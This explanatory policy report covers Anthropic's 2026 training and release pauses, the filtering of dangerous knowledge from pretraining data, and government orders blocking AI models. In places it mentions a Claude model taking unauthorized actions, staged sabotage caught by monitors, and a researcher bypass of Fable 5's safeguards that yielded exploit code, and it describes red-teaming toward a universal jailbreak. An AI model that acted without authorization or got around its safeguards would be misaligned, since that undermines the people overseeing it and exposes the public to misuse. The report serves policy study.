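Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland estimates that it would put off fully automated AI research by only two or three days.

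Moving people away from building models could have a longer effect. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already reassigned dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period that begins after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The wait applies only to research meant to make future models more capable, so staff could still use the model to study safety. The Straits Times reports that the period could get longer over time.

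News reports differed on whether Anthropic had announced a pause on releases or a delay in training, and it had done both. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

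| What Anthropic delayed | Main risk it addressed |
|---|---|
| Pretraining its next model | Theft and misalignment |
| Releasing finished models | Misuse by customers |
| Full internal use of one model | Harmful actions by the model and weak internal controls |
| Using a new model to improve its successors, for 14 days | AI research advancing too fast to control |

Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading only eleven days earlier, rose about 7% when the market opened that morning and closed up 15.9%. Investors evidently did not expect the announcement to do the business much damage, but the delay may not have caused the rise. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption, though the company had not confirmed them and some experts doubted them. Still, a company that can gain billions of dollars in value on the day it announces a pause has a reason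 to announce one, so outsiders need a way to find out what it actually stopped.

### Checking a pause from outside

Outsiders can see when a company withdraws a product, but not when it cancels a training run. The company might not have been ready to start the run, or it might use the same chips to improve another model. A 14-day wait is even harder to verify, because nobody outside the company knows when the model finished training or how staff used it afterward.

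A pause is easier for outsiders to check if the company publicly announces in advance the specific criteria for ending it. Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that product teams stopped developing new features, and that each reassigned team had to meet "exit criteria" for security before returning to its old job.

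The conditions for resuming training have been vaguer. OpenAI described many of its new controls on August 18, but did not specify a test result that would allow its largest run to restart. Anthropic's November delay ends when the company is satisfied with its own progress. It could instead have promised to wait until an outside team had tried and failed for a month to steal a dummy set of weights. Another condition might be that monitors catch 95% of the sabotage attempts that testers stage.

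A company can still change its conditions when they become inconvenient. Mowshowitz expects both Anthropic and OpenAI to rewrite or otherwise get around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless. A company may have a good reason to relax a rule, such as discovering that its test was badly designed. But if it published the original conditions, it would at least have to explain the change.

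Some evidence must remain private, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help thieves. Evaluators with inside access can examine it without publishing it. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. If evaluators could also see its training schedules and computing records, they could confirm that a planned run had stopped and check whether the chips had gone to similar work. They could verify the waiting period from records of who had used the new model, and for what.

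METR's earlier project inside the four companies shows the limits of voluntary checks. Before approving the release of its private information, any company could withdraw without the public finding out. Companies could also have METR remove or anonymise such information, and METR gave details of these changes only if it thought the omissions were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that needing good relations with the companies had affected its decisions, including how hard it resisted some of those changes.

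However, the companies could not veto the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. Evaluators would provide a stronger check if companies also had to disclose when they end an evaluator's access, and if both sides agreed beforehand on what the evaluator may publish. Amodei wants a law requiring embedded evaluators, which would make it harder for companies to exclude those who criticise them.

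Employees could check a company's controls more often than outsiders can. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers giving this job to a permanent internal team, as many banks and public companies do. It notes that external checks largely leave out the risks of using frontier models before release. An internal team could notice within days that a filter was not running on contractors' chats, but its members would still be employees of the company they were checking. An outside evaluator should confirm the most important findings, especially whether the company met its published conditions before it resumed training.

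## Can a dangerous capability be left out of a model?

A developer that keeps a dangerous model to itself still has to guard it, and the public loses the model's other abilities too. Both problems would be smaller if the developer could train a model that lacked only the dangerous skill. A thief could not unlock a skill the model had never learned, and customers would lose little besides that skill.

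The most direct method is data filtering, or removing text about a dangerous topic from the data before training. Language models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining text, so removing the text on a subject should leave a model with little knowledge of it.

### How data filtering works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a five-step procedure to try to train a language model that lacked knowledge of biological weapons but was otherwise normal.

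1. Define the topic. They used WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions about knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself.
2. Score the documents. A simple program searched all the training text for terms typical of the topic and flagged any document with at least two of them. More than 90% of documents had fewer.
3. Remove the suspicious ones. The strict version of the filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, a small language model took a second look at documents from the last stage of training and let almost half of the flagged ones back in.
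4. Train the model. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining text, and an identical model on the unfiltered text.
5. Test for both kinds of ability. They compared the models on the unwanted topic and on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on the general tests. On the unwanted topic, they did no better than chance when they had to assess each possible answer separately, but somewhat better than chance when they could compare the answers.

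A poor test could have hidden this result. Always picking the longest answer to the original multiple-choice questions would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a classifier to score how harmful each pretraining document was and removed those above a threshold. The filtered model answered 30.8% of the questions about dangerous topics correctly, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered one. Guessing would again get 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Other abilities, including ordinary chemistry and biology,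 did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model was barely better than guessing, so we can't tell from this experiment how much knowledge filtering would remove from a frontier model.

A stricter threshold removes more dangerous documents but also more harmless ones, and ordinary chemistry and biology are affected first. It is also hard to predict whether a filter will work. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents was based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on all the training text. When the researchers used it only as a second check on flagged documents, the model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered text.

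One cause of such errors is that a harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous topic, so if an article about farming includes one sentence about treating a disease, their method removes that sentence and keeps the rest. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exams and lost a little ability in biology, but had no noticeable loss in other subjects.

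Filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the most dangerous models are large. Filtering also made refusals easier to teach. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest this is because the filtered model only had to detect that a subject was unfamiliar.

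Some frontier developers already filter their data. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it removed hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of the open-weight model it released that August. But EleutherAI, which co-led the O'Brien study, notes in its summary *Deep Ignorance* that companies do not describe how they filter, how much they remove or what difference it makes. Stella Biderman, one of the study's researchers, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining to protect trade secrets and because they worry about copyright.

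### Removing knowledge after training

A developer can also train a model on unfiltered data and try to remove the dangerous knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. This is much cheaper than retraining from scratch on filtered data. But unlearning usually suppresses knowledge without erasing it, and a little more training brings it back.

O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can undo existing methods with at most several hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment to the weights. Their models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about the unwanted topic. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo the methods they applied after the original training, but the models trained on filtered data still lacked the knowledge. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could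 therefore accidentally restore knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for filtering whole documents. Their document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much further training to catch up as a model that had gone through unlearning, while their token-filtered model needed 13 times as much. The two studies used different topics, models and unlearning methods, so it is unclear how large the advantage would be for a frontier model.

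Even resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much protection in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attack of that length costs about $50 in computing, if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think the text may be the bigger obstacle. The questions and documents for the WMDP benchmark cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection would probably require rarer expertise.

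A filtered model can also use information it never learned if that information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. An AI agent that can search the web could find such text itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person could run the same search, so the model would add little. This argument is weaker if the person could find a technical paper but would need help to understand it.

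Circuit breaking, one of the methods the researchers applied after training, scrambles a model's processing of a topic. It did stop models from using the summaries, so it can complement filtering. But all the defences failed when the researchers combined further training with information in the prompt.

On a hosted model, the developer could make use of the same weakness by filtering a subject out of the model, then letting only trusted users connect it to a database on that subject. A vaccine laboratory would get the help it needed, while other users would get a model containing little information about dangerous viruses.

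Another way to serve both groups is to store the knowledge in a removable part of the model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method AE Studio developed with Anthropic. GRAM adds a separate group of artificial neurons for each sensitive subject. During training on virology text, only the virology group changes. The developer can later delete that group or keep it for approved users. With four subjects, one training run gives the developer 16 possible combinations of kept and deleted groups.

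In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. GRAM could therefore preserve some of the benefits lost to filtering without the expense of training a second model. Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

### Biological models that have not seen certain viruses

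Filtering the training data is the main safeguard for specialised biological models, because developers usually publish the weights and so can't rely on screening users' requests. A protein language model learns from amino acid sequences, much as a chatbot learns from text, and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The developers of ESM3 left many viral proteins out of the training data for its open version to make it harder to design dangerous viruses. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from whole genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

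These exclusions also affect legitimate research, because scientists need the same predictions about viral mutations to design vaccines and judge whether new variants are worrying. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the exclusion made the open version of ESM3 substantially worse at these predictions but hardly changed its performance on other proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI Security Institute, tested how well excluding viral data from training limits a protein model's abilities with viral proteins. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral data. Larger models are normally better at predicting the effects of mutations. On viral proteins, the models trained without viral data improved with size only about 36% as much as those trained with it, compared with 99% as much on other proteins. The true figure for viral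 proteins could be anywhere from 13% to 60%.

Further training on the excluded data restored almost all of the lost performance for less than $80 in computing, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size and might become a barrier for much larger models. Most of the relevant data are public, so they are easier to collect than they would be for a language model. The researchers did not release their models or the code for the further training.

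Earlier researchers had trained Evo 2 on some of the viral genomes left out of its original training data, which improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. But they had no unfiltered version to compare it with, so they could not tell how much the exclusion had achieved. Maiwald and colleagues had an unfiltered version, but their tests measured predictions about viral proteins, not how much a model would help someone cause harm. One family of viruses also accounted for most of the lost performance, so the average can mislead.

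A narrower exclusion would harm research less. Leaving out only proteins from viruses that infect humans removed 0.11% of the data, while leaving out all viral proteins and their close relatives removed 4.8%. In the largest model tested with both exclusions, the broad one raised the error on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much as the narrow one. The effect stayed mostly within the excluded families, because the models did not learn much about one family from another. Restricting access to newly collected data on a dangerous virus could therefore keep models weak on that virus, at least until someone else published similar data.

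Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model can be worthwhile even if retraining can restore it. Suppose an open-weight biology model would bring $20 million of benefits a month, $1 million of which depends on knowledge of viruses, and that this knowledge would also cause $5 million of expected harm a month. If half of that harm comes from people who lack the skill or patience to retrain the model, leaving out the viral data prevents $2.5 million of expected harm a month and loses at most $1 million of benefits. The loss may be smaller because virologists can retrain the model too.

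If the expected harm were $50 million a month, the same exclusion would still leave $25 million of harm against $19 million of benefits, so the developer should withhold the weights.

### Why hacking skill is harder to leave out

Facts about a particular virus come from a small share of the training data, so a developer can find and remove most of them, but habits such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes don't depend on particular documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this difference explains why their filtering worked, while earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate. Chen and colleagues propose also removing papers about how an AI could deceive or sabotage its developers. By the same reasoning, removing those papers might keep a model from learning specific methods but not from behaving deceptively.

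Hacking relies on general programming skill as well as facts about known flaws. An engineer who repairs a program has to work out what it will do with unexpected input, and an attacker needs the same understanding to break it. A developer could remove every hacking manual from the training data and still produce a model that can find new flaws by reading code.

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic said it did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks and that the model's hacking ability came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post, questions whether general progress was the main cause and suggests that explicit reinforcement learning on hacking may have been. If that is right, a developer could avoid much of the danger by not training the model on hacking.

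While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce its hacking ability relative to its other skills, according to ITPro. Mowshowitz found in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the model was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 but more capable overall. We would expect this if the experiment worked, but Anthropic did not publish results for an otherwise identical model trained without the intervention.

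Anthropic then chose not to train Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on security tasks, as its *Introducing Claude Opus 5* explains. The table compares them with Mythos 5, using results from the Opus 5 *System Card* (2026). Anthropic switched off the models' safeguards for these tests.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets in open-source software where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
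| Complete exploits in the same test | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Attempts that produced a working exploit for part of Firefox | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Complete exploits for the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript | 2 | 99 | 132 |

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but clearly worse at exploiting them. Practice may matter more for exploiting flaws than for finding them, although Mythos 5 may also be a stronger model in general. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is more informative because Anthropic avoided security training for both Opus models. Complete exploits in the Chrome test still rose from 2 with Opus 4.8 to 99 with Opus 5, so leaving out this training may have delayed the skill but did not prevent it. These results make Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview more plausible, but they cannot show whether that model also had special training.

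The AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 and judged it about as good as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, poorly defended networks from inside. The model completed one simulated attack in eight of its ten attempts at it.

The tests of GRAM don't show that it solves this problem. Cybersecurity was one of the four subjects that its developers could remove, but they measured how well the models predicted text about cybersecurity, not whether the models could break into a computer. The models were also far smaller than Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

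Anthropic therefore still relies on classifiers for Opus 5. The classifiers let anyone use the model to look for flaws in source code, which mostly helps people repair their own software, but block requests to write exploits unless the user has special approval.

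## How have governments justified blocking AI capabilities?

Developers choose their own classifiers and release dates, but a government can overrule them. Governments have given three main reasons for doing so: a use of AI violates people's rights whatever its benefits, a product breaks an existing law, or a model is an urgent danger to national security. The reason affects a company's options, because the company can change a product that breaks the law but can't make an abusive practice acceptable by adding a filter.

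A government can also block a capability carelessly or for political reasons. We can judge a block by asking what the government must prove, where the company can appeal, when the block ends and whether anyone counts the benefits people lose.

### Uses that the European Union bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2, 2025. It bans certain practices, not models.

| Banned practice | Main limits and exceptions |
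|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people into bad decisions | Applies only if significant harm follows or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty | Applies only if significant harm follows or is reasonably likely |
| Scoring people on their behaviour or character | Applies only if the score leads to unfair treatment, or to worse treatment in an unrelated setting |
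| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Applies only if the prediction relies solely on profiling or personality |
| Collecting faces indiscriminately from the web or security cameras to build a recognition database | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Deducing race, religion, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling of lawfully acquired data, and some police work |
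| Live identification of people in public by the police, usually from their faces | Searches for missing people and certain victims, threats to life, terrorism, and suspects in serious crimes |

Most of these practices are illegal even if nobody can show that a particular system caused harm. A company that collects billions of photos of faces from the web, as Clearview AI did, can't defend itself by showing that its database helped solve murders. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's global annual revenue, whichever is higher.

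But the legislators did consider benefits when they wrote the exceptions. Police may use live face recognition to look for a kidnapped child if their country has passed a law allowing it and a court or independent authority approves the search. In an emergency, they can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the results if it is refused. None of the Act applies to military or national security uses, so it would not have settled Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

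The exceptions can weaken the protection where people need it most. Article 5 bans software that infers people's religion from their faces, which seems to cover the street-camera software in the earlier hypothetical example. But the customer in that example was a police force, which may benefit from the exception for sorting biometric data in law enforcement.

In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the bans in Article 5. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. In one of their examples, Article 5 lets a call centre analyse its customers' voices for signs of anger, but not its employees' voices. The science is equally doubtful in both cases, but an employee can't easily refuse and may lose a job because of the result.

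The EU has also used Article 5 to respond to a new harm. Around the start of 2026, people used the chatbot Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into large numbers of sexual images. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments agreed to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They gave companies until December 2 to comply. The same agreement postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools.

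The agreed ban covers tools made for this purpose and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it. An app that undresses people in photographs has to leave the market, but a general image generator can stay if its developer adds adequate safeguards. This keeps most of the benefits of image generators. The ban is hard to apply to open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards, so regulators will have to decide what a developer could reasonably have done before releasing the model.

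### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The Italian data protection authority, known as the Garante, did not object to chatbots in general. In its order of March 30, 2023, it argued that OpenAI was probably breaking the EU's data protection law in four ways:

- OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data.
- It had no legal basis for using so much personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT gave false information about real people.
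- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13.

The Garante also cited a data leak ten days earlier that had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Without first hearing OpenAI's side, it issued an emergency order for the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI complied by blocking the service there.

On April 11 the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do to get the order suspended. By the end of the month, the company had to explain its use of data, choose a valid legal basis for it, let people object to it, and ask users their age. It also had to let people have false statements about them corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible. It had until September to introduce a proper system for checking ages.

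OpenAI made enough of these changes to reopen ChatGPT in Italy on April 28. It offered to delete false information, which it said it could not yet correct. It did not have to retrain the model, so Italians got back essentially the same capability with better notices, an objection form and an age question.

The Garante could have set the same deadlines without blocking the service first. Its order probably made OpenAI act faster, but in the meantime people lost every use of ChatGPT, including those that had nothing to do with the alleged violations. The Garante didn't weigh this loss, and economists still disagree about how large it was.

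OpenAI could appeal, but the process was slow. The Garante fined the company €15 million in December 2024, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. That ruling came three years after the block and couldn't make up for the month OpenAI was offline. The published conditions were more useful to OpenAI than the appeal, because meeting them could end the block within weeks.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

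On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order came in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the danger. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, a source told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

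US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited a flaw. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the findings. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the White House had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had declined.

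Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and, as far as it knew, consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and repair any flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight other models it asked to write the exploit succeeded, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

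On June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster reports of bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

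The new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 passed these requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found coding more restricted and could not get answers to basic biology questions. The new classifier may not have caused the biology complaints, because it concerned security and Fable 5 had restricted biology since its launch.

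### Did the remedy match the danger?

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's method added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Closing that gap therefore added very little security, and it made the model less useful to programmers.

The government's better argument was that one bypass may be a sign of others. Fable 5 was safe to sell only because its safeguards kept users from the hacking skill that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. SiliconANGLE quotes Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute, whose team got harmful answers from Fable 5 within hours and, after two more days, could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. Davies called this substantial progress towards a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous skills. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal bypass.

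With safeguards, the software model from the earlier sections brought $270 million of benefits and $200 million of expected harm a month. If someone reports a possible bypass, the expected harm rises to $400 million a month if the bypass is universal, meaning it defeats every safeguard, and stays the same if it is narrow. Switching the model off while testers investigate is then worthwhile only if the chance of a universal bypass is above 35%. At 5%, a two-week suspension would cost society about $30 million.

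The probability needed to justify switching a model off is much lower when the possible harm is greater. If a universal bypass would raise the expected harm to $2 billion a month, a 4% chance of one would be enough. Officials may have had secret evidence of a danger this large, but Anthropic says they gave it only a verbal account of a narrow bypass, so neither the company nor the public could check whether they did.

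Even if the danger was serious, nationality was a poor way to decide who should lose access. The order allowed an American criminal to use Fable 5 but not a British hospital. The British politician Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the order "cartoonish" and pointed out that the same administration favoured exporting advanced chips to China (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

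Including Mythos 5 in the order made even less sense as a response to the reported flaw. Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the vetted users of Mythos 5 already had a version with fewer safeguards. A narrower order could have required Anthropic to send all security requests to Opus 4.8 while testers examined the bypass, and left Fable 5 available for everything else.

Some people thought the administration was punishing Anthropic again after their dispute over military use. But according to DW, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which is some evidence against this. The security researcher Peter Girnus, whom Kahn also quotes, blamed Anthropic's own warnings, arguing that a company that keeps presenting its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. A company that expects this reaction may disclose less about the dangers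 of its next model.

The EU's bans, Italy's order and the US order also gave companies very different protection.

| | EU's Article 5 | Italy's order | US order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government had to show | That the system fits a banned category | Likely breaches of data protection law | A national security concern, without public details |
| Right of appeal | National courts | Italian courts | Very limited |
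| When the block ends | No fixed date, but the Commission reviews the list every year | When the company meets published conditions | When the Commerce Department decides |
| Benefits people lose | Considered in advance, through exceptions | Not weighed | Not weighed in public |

The US order would have been difficult to appeal because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, but a court is unlikely to question officials' judgment about how dangerous a model is.

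### Testing models before release

The US government prefers to find problems before a model comes out. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024.

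In the June 2 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump told officials to design a broader voluntary process with four steps.

1. Officials test a model's hacking ability with a classified set of tests.
2. If the model passes a certain level, the director of the National Security Agency designates it a "covered frontier model".
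3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can protect important computer systems first.

This is the defenders-first approach of Project Glasswing, with the government helping to decide who counts as a defender. The 30-day limit also caps how long people go without the model's benefits. But the tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

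Trump's order does not authorise compulsory licences or give companies rights they can enforce in court, and it leaves every department's existing powers in place. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against models already on sale. A developer that declines a voluntary test therefore has to consider what else the government might do.

The rules of the process are still secret. Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but Semafor reported in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing. On September 9, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to publish it. The framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026) called the process a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open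 Questions* and noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the deadlines, how officials reach a decision, or a company's options if it disagrees. Small developers that were not at the briefing have the most to lose, since they can't prepare for rules they haven't seen.

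In late September, Trump and six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

### New York drops its ban on unsafe releases

New York nearly gave the courts a role in these decisions. The RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

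Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to change it, and the 2026 amendments removed the ban. The final law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

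The original wording didn't explain how much risk was unreasonable, so a developer might have found out only when the state sued. Courts apply similar standards to other dangerous products, but they can usually draw on many earlier accidents. The final law avoids this problem by holding each company to its own published rules. A company can therefore reduce its legal duties by promising less. Anthropic promised less when it dropped its pause commitment, though it did so for its own reasons.

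New York's experience is typical. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares laws and bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state proposals failed while more modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law.

### Amodei's proposed blocking power

Two days before the Commerce Department's order, Amodei had asked Congress to let the government block AI models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared them to airliners, which need a regulator's approval to fly. He wanted compulsory testing for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the others worse. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. OpenAI had made a weaker proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator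 in OpenAI's proposal would have no power to stop a deployment.

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The framework offers several options for enforcement. In the most developed one, an agency could act only if:

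- the developer had not published the required reports or evaluations
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic suggests preventing abuse by requiring the agency to sue and let a court decide. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could act before a court ruled, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could ask for a fast review by a judge.

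Under these rules, the June order would probably have failed or been much shorter. The agency could not have acted on its own reading of Amazon's report. It would have needed Anthropic or an independent evaluator to find significant risk, and then a court to agree. It would also have had to explain why GPT-5.5 could stay on sale.

The same restrictions could make the agency too weak. If the evaluator missed a danger that the agency's own experts had noticed, the agency could not act. Developers would also choose and pay their evaluators at first, so they might look for lenient ones. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign them at random.

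The proposal doesn't require anyone to weigh a model's benefits. A "significant risk" of catastrophe would be enough to block both a model that might cure a common cancer and one that makes better advertisements. The earlier comparison with drug approval suggests that a regulator should accept more risk for the cancer model. The proposal could at least require an agency to show that no safeguard or restricted release would reduce the danger enough.

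Sacks had already accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that favours it. Large companies can afford tests and lawyers more easily than small ones, though the proposed thresholds would exempt small developers. Those thresholds would exempt even a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model, so Anthropic suggests eventually adding one based on capability. No American agency could have recalled GLM-5.3 once Z.ai had published its weights in China.

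In November, Amodei outlined a broader proposal that would let the government block a training run as well as a release (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). An agency would set capability thresholds and stop models that reached them without matching safety and security, even if there was no immediate danger. Parekh calls this "something close to a license to train" and notes that OpenAI's leaders, who proposed shared limits on the same day, did not mention a role for government.

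Blocking a training run would also guard against theft of the model and dangerous internal use, which a ban on releases cannot do. But the agency would have to act before anyone could test the finished model. It could test earlier versions, or pause a run partway to test the partly trained model, but capabilities sometimes improve faster than expected. A mistaken block would be hard to discover, because nobody would find out what the model could have done. An expiry date would therefore be especially useful, since the agency would need newer evidence to renew the block.

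### Banning superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, rather than leave the decision to case-by-case testing. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

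Like Article 5, the bill defines in advance what is forbidden, so officials would not have to prove that a particular model was about to cause a disaster. This helps if the first clear proof might be the disaster itself. However, the practices the EU banned already existed, so legislators could see whom they harmed. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so Congress would have to ban it by listing traits that might lead to one. Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the list is too broad.

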